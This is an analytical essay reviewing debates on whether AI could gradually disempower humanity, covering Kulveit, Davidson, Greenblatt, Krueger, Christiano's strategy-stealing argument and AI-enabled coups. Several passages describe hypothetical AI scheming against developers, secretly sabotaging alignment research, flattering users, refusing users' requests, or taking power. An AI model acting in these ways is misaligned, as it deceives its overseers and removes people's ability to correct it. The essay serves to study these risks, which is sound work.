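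A decent life may also cost more than the optimists expect. Leicht points out that a medieval peasant's standard of living would be very cheap today, but nobody can buy it, because the goods on sale have become better and more expensive. A government could therefore fail to meet people's needs even if it never cut their payments.

### Norms that last for a while

Leicht thinks goodwill depends on circumstances that full automation would remove. Today most people work and can imagine losing their job or falling ill, so welfare still feels partly like shared insurance. A small group of owners who could never need welfare might come to see it as a gift to strangers. They might cut it slowly and expect people to be grateful for what remained.

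Some evidence suggests that people value work for more than money. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, and a fifth would keep it even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. A survey of this kind cannot establish whether they would care less about one another without jobs.

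Leicht's example of goodwill running out is American foreign aid. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed the agency. Foreign aid had cost only about 1% of the federal budget, and Leicht notes that neither this low cost nor the large reported benefits protected it. This is a fair answer to the claim that the rich would support everyone else simply because it would be cheap. It is weaker evidence about how a government would treat its own citizens, because people in other countries could not vote against the cuts. The agency had also lasted for more than sixty years, although goodwill was never the only motive and Cold War strategy explains part of its survival.

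Both sides of the wider dispute cite the decline of Europe's monarchs. Kulveit uses it to question whether people would stay in charge just because the law said so. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose history goes back to the 13th century, still collects British taxes in the king's name. Kings once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but now they have almost no say. People might likewise own AI companies on paper, or sign laws that AI systems had drafted, without really controlling either.

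A critic of this argument replies that kings lost their power through violence. The English Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused. If so, the closest parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which seems to resemble a sudden takeover more than gradual disempowerment.

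The critic is right that force began the decline of royal power, but it does not explain every later step. No British monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708. Sweden's 1974 constitution removed its king's last political powers when nobody was threatening a revolution. By then, kings had lost the important contests, and their remaining formal powers were of little use to them. Their loss also fits the idea that power follows leverage, since Parliament's strength came largely from its control over taxes that the Crown needed. The monarchs who gave way kept their palaces, so it is at least possible to lose nearly all power and still live very well.

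Leicht's claim that people could not win their rights back is the most worrying part of the third position, and the hardest to check. Countries have recovered democracy many times. In Poland, striking shipyard workers helped force the communist government to negotiate. In Portugal, army officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. These recoveries depended on workers who could stop production and soldiers who could change sides, so they give little reason to expect a similar recovery in a society that has replaced both.

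No society has yet run without human labour, and even the richest oil states need officials and soldiers, so we cannot learn from history how long rights would last under full automation. The history of oil states does give people a reason to secure rights early, because oil has done more to keep dictatorships in power than to bring down established democracies. A strong democracy might well survive for decades. But every democracy that has lasted that long had citizens whose work was still worth something, and we do not know how much this helped it survive.

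## How losses in the economy, politics and culture could feed each other, and what could stop them

Democracies usually have several ways to repair a failing institution. Voters can elect a government that breaks up a monopoly, courts can block a government that ignores the law, and journalists can expose abuses by companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these repairs would work if AI made people less necessary in the economy, politics and culture at once. Voters could not rely on the state to restrain companies if the state no longer needed voters either. They might also not want it to restrain companies if AI had changed their opinions.

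### How one round of automation could lead to the next

A process is self-reinforcing if its results make it stronger, and self-correcting if they make it weaker. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (2025) gives a political example of each. Oligarchs can use their wealth to gain power, which makes them even wealthier, but the discontent this causes can lead to protests and reforms that reduce their influence.

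Suppose a freight company replaces most of its drivers with AI. The law still requires a human driver on some routes, so the company spends part of its extra profit on lobbying and on advertisements about accidents caused by tired drivers. The advertisements may well be accurate. The drivers' union has lost members and can no longer stop deliveries, while the finance ministry has come to rely on the company's taxes. Parliament drops the requirement, and the company automates the remaining routes. It now has more money to spend on getting the next law changed, and fewer people have a reason to oppose the change.

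A loop like this can level off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first round removes 10,000 jobs. If each round leads to another that is half as large, total losses level off at 20,000. If each round is instead 20% larger than the last, the losses continue until no jobs remain. But if protest blocks half of every new round in that second case, each round is only 60% as large as the one before, and the total levels off at 25,000. Anyone who predicts unstoppable losses therefore has to show that the loop is stronger than the resistance to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe many links between the economy, culture and the state, but do not estimate how strong they are.

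In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, Davidson asks why the links would not work the other way. The three systems start out serving people fairly well, so they might keep one another that way. People who still had money from investments or taxes could keep paying for culture they liked and supporting politicians who served them. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the economy and culture could be tightly linked and still both go wrong. The co-author worried mainly that people would come to believe they should hand as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could spread this belief even among people who had not lost any money.

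Using one system to repair another can also make people more dependent on the system doing the repair. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then need the government to keep paying. Davidson wondered why this would be more fragile than today, when all property already depends on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

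Politicians might also overlook people's gradual loss of influence because it never becomes an emergency. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that rush to help industries close to collapse while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. The aid calms the public but doesn't change the trend. This is a plausible account of how governments behave, but the paper's forecast that within about thirty years democracy will exist in form only is speculation.

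### Why harmful ideas might stop dying out

Cultural disempowerment means that people lose influence over the ideas, customs and art that shape how they live. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so those that did enough harm to the people who held them tended to disappear. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have only a few. This check was loose, and foot-binding survived in China for centuries, but a society that adopted an idea that stopped its people from farming or raising children was unlikely to last.

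Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken the check on harmful beliefs. AI systems could write songs, run social media accounts and act as people's friends, so an idea could spread widely even if the people who believed it were doing badly. If machines also did the work and the fighting, a country with ruinous beliefs might not become poorer or lose wars.

Davidson considers this one of the paper's best points, but expects people to keep control as consumers, because those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were doing well. Kulveit replied that this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely determines what people want. His example was a group of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing debate in America. He thinks they even affect the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million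 times richer than the people running them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, but people also own the companies that produce clickbait, and competition for attention still pushes them to make more.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that AI would make it easy for any side to produce witty content. French aristocrats read Voltaire, although he attacked their privileges, because hardly anyone on their own side was as witty. With AI, groups that wanted people to stay in charge could make content about as entertaining as everyone else's, even if they produced only 1% of the total, and people could choose the message they preferred. This would protect people who already wanted to keep control and could find that 1%, but it would do less for someone whose AI companion had slowly changed their mind.

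*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than Kulveit and colleagues and calls culture the entry point. People use their values to govern the economy and the state, so distorted values lead to bad politics, then to weak regulation, then to more AI and further distortion. The loss would be hard to notice because people would judge their new culture by the values it had given them. As evidence, the paper says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results. That claim is much too confident. During the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in polarisation. The experiment could not detect slower effects or effects on society as a whole, but *Memetic Capture* would need to show that those effects exist.

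### Accumulated damage and sudden collapse

Slow harm could also end in collapse, rather than in a society that runs smoothly without people. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, set out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), is that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until an ordinary shock caused an irreversible collapse.

In her illustration, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. None of these problems is fatal by itself, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust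 anything they read cannot agree on how to respond. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, society becomes less resilient, meaning less able to absorb a shock. Gradual disempowerment is a decline in people's influence, which can happen without a cyberattack or blackout. AI systems could keep the power stations running while ignoring what people wanted. A society could also be fragile while people remained firmly in charge of it. A collapse might even interrupt disempowerment, since AI systems need electricity too.

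One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares the gradual weakening of society by AI to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not spread and nobody tightened the rules. When reserves fell too low, the system suddenly lost its ability to absorb shocks. If AI weakens society in the same way, there may be no medium-sized accident that frightens governments into acting. After the crisis, central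 banks began to run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing something similar for AI.

### What if people fight back?

In both accounts, the harms mostly strengthen one another. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says the accounts leave out everything that could slow the harms, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička thinks they pay too little attention to how people have reacted to earlier technologies.

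People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the cause. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička adds that office workers may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, and the European Union's employment and welfare laws may soften the shock there.

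Jedlička expects AI companies and the people who depend on them for a living to defend AI, and people who have lost jobs or independence to oppose it. Their conflict could begin before AI can replace most people. He calls this possibility a "social singularity", in which the mere expectation of superhuman AI causes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. People's reaction to a prediction of disempowerment could then prevent it from coming true.

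People do resist in these accounts, so the charge that nobody does is too strong. The real disagreement is about whether they would win. Kasirzadeh's scenario has protests and riots, and she allows for temporary recoveries. In one of her examples, citizens object to surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to defeat it.

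The historical evidence does not settle this in Jedlička's favour. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. Jedlička admits that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt. Differences in how fast countries adopt AI would help only if the slower ones could stay slow while their rivals grew richer and better armed. His criticism still makes a smooth, worldwide decline seem less likely, since some countries might avoid it and others might reach the same outcome through conflict.

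### Whether people could respond in time

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because the process would be slow. People could watch it begin, learn far more about it than they can today, and use advanced AI to find remedies. No one would be directing the process, whereas an AI system or a group of people trying to seize power would fight every countermeasure, and the danger might become obvious only when it was too late.

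He also thinks the few dozen people who run the leading AI countries and companies could coordinate. Each may gain by racing ahead, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. But people who face this choice repeatedly can cooperate by threatening to retaliate against anyone who cheats. The leaders would also have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them, if AI was aligned.

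One problem with waiting is that the benefits would probably come first, and people might not notice that politicians had stopped listening until they no longer had the influence to repair the damage. Vredenburgh's banks also looked healthy until very late. If the whole process took only a few years, waiting would also leave little time to act.

Competition can also make it hard for leaders to stop harm. A chief executive who sees that one department is doing harm can close it, but if every rival is doing the same harm, closing it may only give them the business. Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. Voters or shareholders could remove a leader who held back.

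Elites might understand the danger and still accept it. One co-author imagines someone deciding, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which their AI can do as it pleases. Anyone who took such a deal would gain an immediate advantage, so more cautious people would have to take similar deals to keep up. Cooperation also requires agreeing on who gets what, and no division is obviously correct. Honest AI advisers might not help, since leaders regularly ignore good advice from humans.

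These replies are good reasons to start some of the work now, particularly on rights and institutions that would be hard to restore, but they do not show that a response would fail. Governments often act late and still do some good. Davidson is right that people would have a huge incentive to act if everyone were about to lose everything, though the incentive would be much weaker if those in charge expected to stay comfortable.

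### Roger's conditions and the missing story

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, commented on Kulveit and colleagues' paper with three conditions that he thought would block most of the loops:

- AI developers who want to prevent their systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements can do so fairly easily.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before people are confident that the systems share human values.
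- No global conflict becomes so intense that people consider it worth risking humanity's destruction.

Under these conditions, Roger expected that owners would know what their AI was doing and could change it, that politicians could stop policies with terrible results, and that people could choose what to read and watch. He was not certain the conditions would hold. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against its developers. He also agreed that if any condition failed, the loops would make that condition hard to restore.

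Roger could not think of a plausible story in which everyone lost without one of these conditions failing first. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If the economy were building golden statues of AI gods while people starved, he asked, why would no politician win an election by promising to stop it? And if AI propaganda had brainwashed a tenth of the population, why would the rest not notice and protect themselves? He wanted a simple story, even a caricature, that ended with AI in power rather than rich shareholders or a dictator.

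One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions failing completely. Companies can manipulate people without lying to them. AI systems might never legally own property but still make most decisions about it. Many investors already have little idea what the companies they own are doing. Roger pointed out that those investors still receive the profits. This is a strong answer, because if shareholders can profit from businesses they do not understand, power would stay with them rather than pass to AI.

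Davidson came closer to providing the story. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Their systems do not seek power, but they spend some resources on aims that nobody else values. People who use these systems freely get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI deserves to pursue its own interests. They prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Cautious people start fewer companies and control less each year. The blocs cannot agree to slow down, because none will let another bloc's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a promise. Eventually, people have to use AI systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce for the systems' own purposes.

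In this story, owners, voters and politicians all lose, so it answers part of Roger's challenge. But nobody starves, and the AI systems take nearly everything for themselves, so the story meets his second condition only if that condition is read so loosely that it means very little. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubted that beliefs could change so much when the older generation, whose deaths usually make room for new ideas, might no longer die. Someone replied that old people tend to lose their influence long before they die.

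Critch's production web scenario has a similar gap, since it does not fully explain why the companies' owners would let the companies use up the oxygen. It is much easier to explain how most people could lose their leverage while a small group of owners keeps theirs.

### Which loops researchers could test

The smallest loop, between an AI system and one user, is the easiest to test. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a system that can only give advice. As its user stops questioning it, the advice has more effect on what the user does. Checking before release that no single answer can cause much harm is therefore not enough, because an answer can do more harm as the user's trust grows. Researchers could follow new users for several months, occasionally insert a mistake into the advice, and record how often the users catch it.

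| Loop | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI advice | People check the advice less over time, although it contains just as many mistakes | People get better at finding mistakes |
| Company wealth and looser laws | Companies that automate gain political influence, win looser rules and then automate faster than similar companies elsewhere | Voters or rival businesses regularly get the rules tightened again |
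| AI-made culture and human preferences | Heavy users come to want things that they had earlier said they would regret wanting | Their wishes stay the same, or change as much among people who rarely use AI |
| Accumulated fragility | Similar shocks do more damage as organisations rely more on AI | Organisations recover faster |

The loop between wealth and law is clear enough to study with existing methods, but it would be hard to separate the effect of lobbying from the merits of a new rule, and the research would take years because laws change slowly. The cultural loop is harder to study because people can also change their minds for good reasons. Researchers cannot use a survey to distinguish manipulation from learning unless they decide beforehand what would count as harm. They could ask people in advance which changes they would regret, but people often fail to predict what they will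 come to value.

Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still have to build and validate models of the accumulative process, and that nobody knows which warning signs would show that a threshold was near. When critics say the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, she replies that the complexity makes it more realistic. But even a realistic hypothesis is of limited use until it rules something out. Jedlička's alternative has the same weakness, because it can explain both people growing attached to AI and people rebelling against it.

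The full loop through the economy, politics and culture is the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues do not specify how much automation it takes to change a law, how long a change in culture takes to affect an election, or how much resistance would reverse the process. Without such estimates, calm years would be consistent with both an unnoticed loss of power and no loss at all.

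## Would AI that follows instructions prevent the slow loss of power?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose their influence even if every AI system reliably does what its developer or user wants. In that case, developers would have solved the technical problem behind the takeover argument, and no AI would scheme, resist a shutdown or seize power on its own account. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, research that makes AI obedient could succeed completely and people could still end up powerless. Otherwise, that research would also deal with most of the slow danger.

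Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit said he meant AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agreed that the danger would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Davidson accepted the modest definition but still thinks such AI would leave so little risk of gradual disempowerment that he worries far more about AI that seeks power.

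The answer also depends on whether "people" means most people or everyone. The main critics accept that obedient AI could leave most people with little power, but they deny that it would do the same to everyone, including the owners of AI companies and the heads of powerful governments.

### Asking the AI what will happen

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects people with power to protect it by asking for advice. Before a board or a government handed its decisions to AI, its members could ask an AI adviser where each arrangement would lead. If the honest answer was that no human would have any power left, they would choose a different arrangement. Self-interest would be enough to motivate this, since directors, shareholders and ministers all want to keep their positions. If a few organisations made the mistake anyway, courts and governments could restrain them, and at worst those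 organisations would keep part of the world's resources.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objected that an organisation that waited hours or weeks for people to decide would lose to one whose AI could hold the equivalent of a meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that people could let AI make nearly all the decisions and still ask it now and then whether they were losing control. He thinks the important question is who finally gets to spend the profits.

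Kulveit doubted that the adviser would be much use. He imagined an AI that politely confirms that its user is losing power and that only sweeping government reform would help. It then refuses to help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. An ordinary user might well get an answer like this, but the head of an AI company probably would not, because the company decides what its AI refuses to do. The example is therefore better support for the fear that most people would lose power than for the fear that everyone would.

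Greenblatt finds it plausible that, even without misaligned AI, more than half of humanity could die in conflicts during a period of explosive AI progress. But he maintains that some humans would still be in control.

### Copying a rival's strategy

A warning helps only if people can act on it without falling behind. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano gave a reason to think they could. The name comes from an argument that in games such as noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never does any harm. Christiano applied this idea to influence over the future. If people have AI as good as their rivals', it can do whatever the rivals do to gain influence, but on their behalf, so they should keep roughly the share of influence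 they started with.

Suppose people own 99 units of resources, an automated company that no human controls owns 1, and anything either side invests grows tenfold.

| What people do | People's resources afterwards | Company's resources afterwards | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest everything, as the company does | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Lose half in a costly mistake, then invest the rest | 495 | 10 | 2% |
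| Invest a tenth and spend the rest on living well | 99 | 10 | 9% |

Christiano used an example much like the one in the last row to show that people could lose some influence simply because they cared about other things. But each of these losses happens once, and people still own most of the resources afterwards.

A recurring disadvantage is much more dangerous. If people's resources grow by 80% each time the company's resources double, the company overtakes them after 44 doublings. That would take about a thousand years if its resources grew at 3% a year, but 44 years if they doubled every year.

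Greenblatt thinks this is his main disagreement with Krueger. He expects that making AI reliable will require a one-time sacrifice, after which it can pursue growth as single-mindedly as any rival's AI and let its owners decide what to do with the proceeds. Krueger expects that people will have to make sacrifices repeatedly to stay in charge. He asks readers to imagine two groups, each made up of people and their AI. Only the more powerful group will survive the week. The people in the first group tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Those in the second give the same order but add that they must be certain to still be in charge at the end. Krueger predicts that the first group will survive, but that its people will no longer run it.

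Greenblatt replied that the second group's AI could do everything the first group's does. The second group's only extra expense would be keeping its people alive, and he estimated that feeding everyone on Earth costs around 1% of GDP. Another commenter said that living as comfortably as today would cost far more than food, and described two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays $5,000 for a human employee and $5,000 for five AI workers, while the other pays for ten AI workers and drives the first out of business. Greenblatt did not dispute that nearly everyone might lose their job this way. However, the owner of the second company could still be human and could pay to keep everyone else alive.

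Krueger's prediction is more convincing if human control means checking the AI's decisions as it makes them, because checking takes time in every round of the competition. Greenblatt's reply works if control means occasionally changing the AI's instructions and collecting the profits, though owners would still have to understand enough to know when to change the instructions.

Competition does more damage if AI is not yet reliable. Greenblatt considered two AI companies, one careful and one reckless, and supposed that the careful one was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. With no delay, it wins half the time. If it stops for a month to work on safety, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If that work has an even chance of succeeding, the chance of winning with safe AI falls to one in six. Greenblatt regards this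 as a serious problem, but he classifies it as a failure to align AI in time rather than gradual disempowerment.

Christiano listed about ten ways copying could fail even if people solved alignment. For example, a rival AI could threaten to release something that kills people but not AIs, and people could not make an equally frightening threat in return. He also worried that people might mistakenly think it was a good idea to hand their resources to an AI that did not share their values.

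For the bargaining-power argument, the main limitation is that copying preserves people's share of what they already own. Even a perfectly loyal AI investor could do little for someone with no savings once their wages stopped. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reason to expect that owners as a group could stay in charge, but it gives little reason to expect the same of workers.

### Misaligned AI or a small ruling group

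In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that any convincing version of the slow scenario involves either misaligned AI or power concentration. He accepts that a story in which obedient AI leaves every human powerless can be coherent, but guesses that this outcome is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or extreme power concentration.

His economic argument is that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could keep adding copies until those wages barely covered the cost of running them, leaving the systems nothing to save. A government could also tax the systems' income at more than 50%. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition should reduce their revenue to their costs. But some companies earn more than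 they spend and use the difference to get further ahead.

David Duvenaud questioned whether most people could share in the owners' income. In early 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good financial advice. He thought this was mostly an unplanned result of rules that protect small investors and discourage companies from selling shares to the public. Kulveit added that it is hard to pick a representative set of investments while technology is transforming the economy. But another commenter pointed out that the same laws would keep most AI systems from investing too. Unequal access therefore favours the people who can legally invest, which leads to the second half of Davidson's dilemma.

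Davidson also finds it hard to see how heads of state or of AI companies would lose their power. Even if competition became fierce, they could retreat to a bunker while their AI delegates fought, then take control of whatever the delegates won. Leaders would have to trust their delegates completely, but in the test case that trust would be justified.

Some AI systems might fall between full obedience and power-seeking, mostly doing as they are told but serving people's interests badly. Davidson thinks the slow scenario is most distinctive with AI of this kind, but doubts that AI would stay this way, because the loss of power would take years and millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, could spend that time on alignment research. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. The danger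 would be a takeover if they secretly sabotaged the work instead. Davidson allows that AI might neither make progress nor sabotage the research, for instance because nobody can specify well enough what people want from a very complicated economy.

He also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss. If AI understood people's aims and pursued them more competently than they do, handing over a decision could give people more control over the result. He compares some human decision-making to letting a ten-year-old make big choices. The comparison works only if people can take decisions back from AI, since a child who objects to their parents' choices usually has to accept them.

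Krueger thinks Davidson sets too high a standard. He argues that a danger can be worth working on even if it is less likely than a coup or a takeover, and that a scenario that depends on misalignment is not far-fetched, because he does not consider today's AI aligned. Both points are fair and support research on gradual disempowerment, but they do not show that it would happen if AI followed instructions.

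### Whose instructions an institution's AI would follow

Kulveit's main answer to the dilemma is that powerful AI would mostly serve institutions rather than individual people. A ministry's AI would carry out the ministry's rules and purposes, whoever was minister. This follows from his view that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He also doubts that AI companies are trying to align their systems with individual users.

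In his reply to Davidson's notes, Kulveit describes two ways a government could set up its AI. The AI could serve the American state as a whole, in which case officials would increasingly approve decisions they had no real part in, until no human had much power over the state. Or it could serve a particular person, such as the president, and the republic would become a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist the second arrangement, which would push governments towards the first.

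Davidson asked why the people in office would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions. He added that protecting the public is one of the state's official purposes, so an AI that served those purposes should do it. Greenblatt made a similar point about companies. Their stated purpose is to benefit their shareholders, who would not benefit from ending up dead or powerless.

These answers work best where one person or a small group can change the instructions. Many institutions make that difficult so that no faction can rewrite the basic rules alone. A constitution, for example, may require two chambers, the courts and a large majority of voters to agree to any change. Today, officials can soften a bad rule by ignoring it or interpreting it generously. If obedient AI applied the rules exactly, officials could lose that freedom, and every one of them might dislike the result but still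 lack the votes to change it. But this would explain a harmful deadlock better than a permanent loss of human control, because officials who were starving under their own government would have a very strong reason to agree on a change.

Formal control might also last longer than real control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who keep their official authority after losing effective influence, and counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a minister who approves everything the AI proposes has not permanently lost power if the minister could still refuse a proposal and have the refusal take effect. But a minister who never refuses will not learn whether a refusal would take effect.

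### Obedient AI and unwise users

Greenblatt assumes that people who want to keep power will ask good questions and listen to the answers. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, is unsure. He proposes a "law of conservation of wisdom": an AI that simply satisfies people's preferences cannot give them wisdom they don't already have. If he is right, leaders who ignore good human advisers may ignore honest AI advisers too.

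Byrnes argues that a person's wishes can conflict. Someone may want to stay in control of their company but also to avoid thinking about unpleasant possibilities. An AI that respects the second wish might say nothing as they lose control. The person could end up miserable even if the AI never disobeyed. When a choice has both good and bad consequences, the AI also influences the person's decision by drawing more attention to one or the other.

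Developers could design AI to give more weight to the wishes people would stand by after careful thought. Byrnes points out that the extra wisdom would then come from the developers' choice of which wishes count, and that someone unwise may not want to build or buy such an AI. The AI would also be changing its users on purpose, so it is less clear that they would be in charge of it. He argues both sides without settling the question.

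Davidson reworked his story about rival blocs for a world where developers have solved alignment. Companies again sell the flattering AI that users prefer. They are reluctant to use honest AI even internally, because it would point out the harm they are doing, and eventually their managers hear only flattery. Governments prefer AI that justifies their competition with rivals. The few people who still want honest advice own less than 1% of the world's wealth, and everyone else dismisses their warnings as attacks. If people vote on how to use the resources of space, this minority cannot even keep its own share for something worthwhile.

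Davidson considered this version unlikely too. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever someone can check the answer, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions that are harder to check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest system for themselves. Strategy-stealing may also limit the loss, because people who listened to good advice would keep their share while others wasted theirs. If only one person in a hundred listened, thoughtful people might have a hundredth of the influence they could have had, but the loss would not keep growing.

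The loss could begin while people still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient, they could win business even if their work reflects human values less faithfully than the work of people without AI. More of the economy's important work would then drift away from what people value. This could happen even if every assistant followed its user's requests. Competition could plausibly change what people produce in this way, although a team that ignored its customers' wishes would lose some customers.

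### Whether correctable AI would be enough

Some critics think researchers could solve the problem by making AI "corrigible", meaning that people can always correct it or switch it off. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, describes a corrigible system as an extension of its user. He compares it to artificial legs that let someone walk where they like, and an independent agent to bearers who carry them in a sedan chair. He argues that if everyone had a corrigible system, AI would make people more capable rather than replace them. Wentworth admits that corrigibility is still an idea, far from a technical plan. Greenblatt agreed with his conclusion but noted that Kulveit and colleagues do not.

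Duvenaud confirmed this. He worries that each person's AI could represent them faithfully and still fail to solve problems that need everyone to cooperate. His example is neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might agree to stop. They might also compete to make binding threats first, or a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of a trick. Duvenaud does not know which is more likely, and says his view depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes cleverer together.

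Duvenaud's other illustration is a forest of monkeys beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But other people in the city work only for their own growth, and the representatives gradually become a small and weak group because they cannot devote themselves to making money. Companies bid enormous sums for the forest, and even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land and then run out of money for rent. Duvenaud acknowledges that the story is complicated. It also assumes that some humans work for no monkey, so it does not fit well with a world in which every AI answers to a person.

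An off switch does not remove the competitive pressure either, since a company that used it could lose customers to rivals that did not. A government could order all of them to stop at once, but it might hold back if it was worried about competition from companies abroad. Losing the technical ability to change course is a large part of the takeover argument, and correctability would prevent that loss. But it would not protect those who change course from losing out to competitors.

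In a related objection to Christiano's argument, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them and pursues what the user would really want, and that rivals can exploit the difference. So the most correctable AI may not be the best at copying a rival's strategy. Christiano replied that he meant AI instructed, for example, to gain resources while keeping the user in control of them, not AI that blindly followed a poor business plan.

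In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small income from the machine economy forever, though he thought they would be very vulnerable. He expected the most likely future to be a mixture, in which people become partly disempowered and then either fail at alignment or lose control in a much faster takeover. His fear therefore does not depend on the test case lasting long.

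The arguments that everyone would lose power even if AI is obedient describe real pressures, but each is weak at its last step, which is to explain why no one who still had power would use it to save themselves.

### When a few people control obedient AI

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents an "alignment dilemma" whose second outcome is worse than the one in Davidson's. AI powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over if it is misaligned. If it is aligned, whoever controls it can dominate humanity instead, and probably no human can be trusted with that much power. Making AI more obedient reduces the first danger but could increase the second, because a dictator who relied on AI would need it to follow orders reliably.

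Davidson thinks the bargaining-power argument works best as an account of how elites could end up with nearly all power without anyone planning it, by letting markets, politics and culture take their course. Duvenaud describes one political route in the interview with Wiblin. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, they could spend their days blocking roads and organising protests, with AI to help them. Governments that tolerate protest today, partly because most people are busy, might decide that they no longer could. They would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since people would no longer need to get to work. Wiblin noted how odd it would be for people to lose their rights and power because they had become more effective protesters.

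One country could also gain power at the expense of others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent dominance by claiming resources that nobody uses yet. In the extreme case, a single country, company or person could hold almost all the world's power.

### Coups without soldiers

Other people might try to seize power deliberately, which until now has always required help. In March 1920 the German nationalist Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin with several thousand troops, but officials refused to carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and he fled after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent soldiers to the parliament, but many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours enough legislators had got inside to vote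 the decree down.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could make such help unnecessary. A few people, or even one, could then carry out a successful coup, even in an established democracy.

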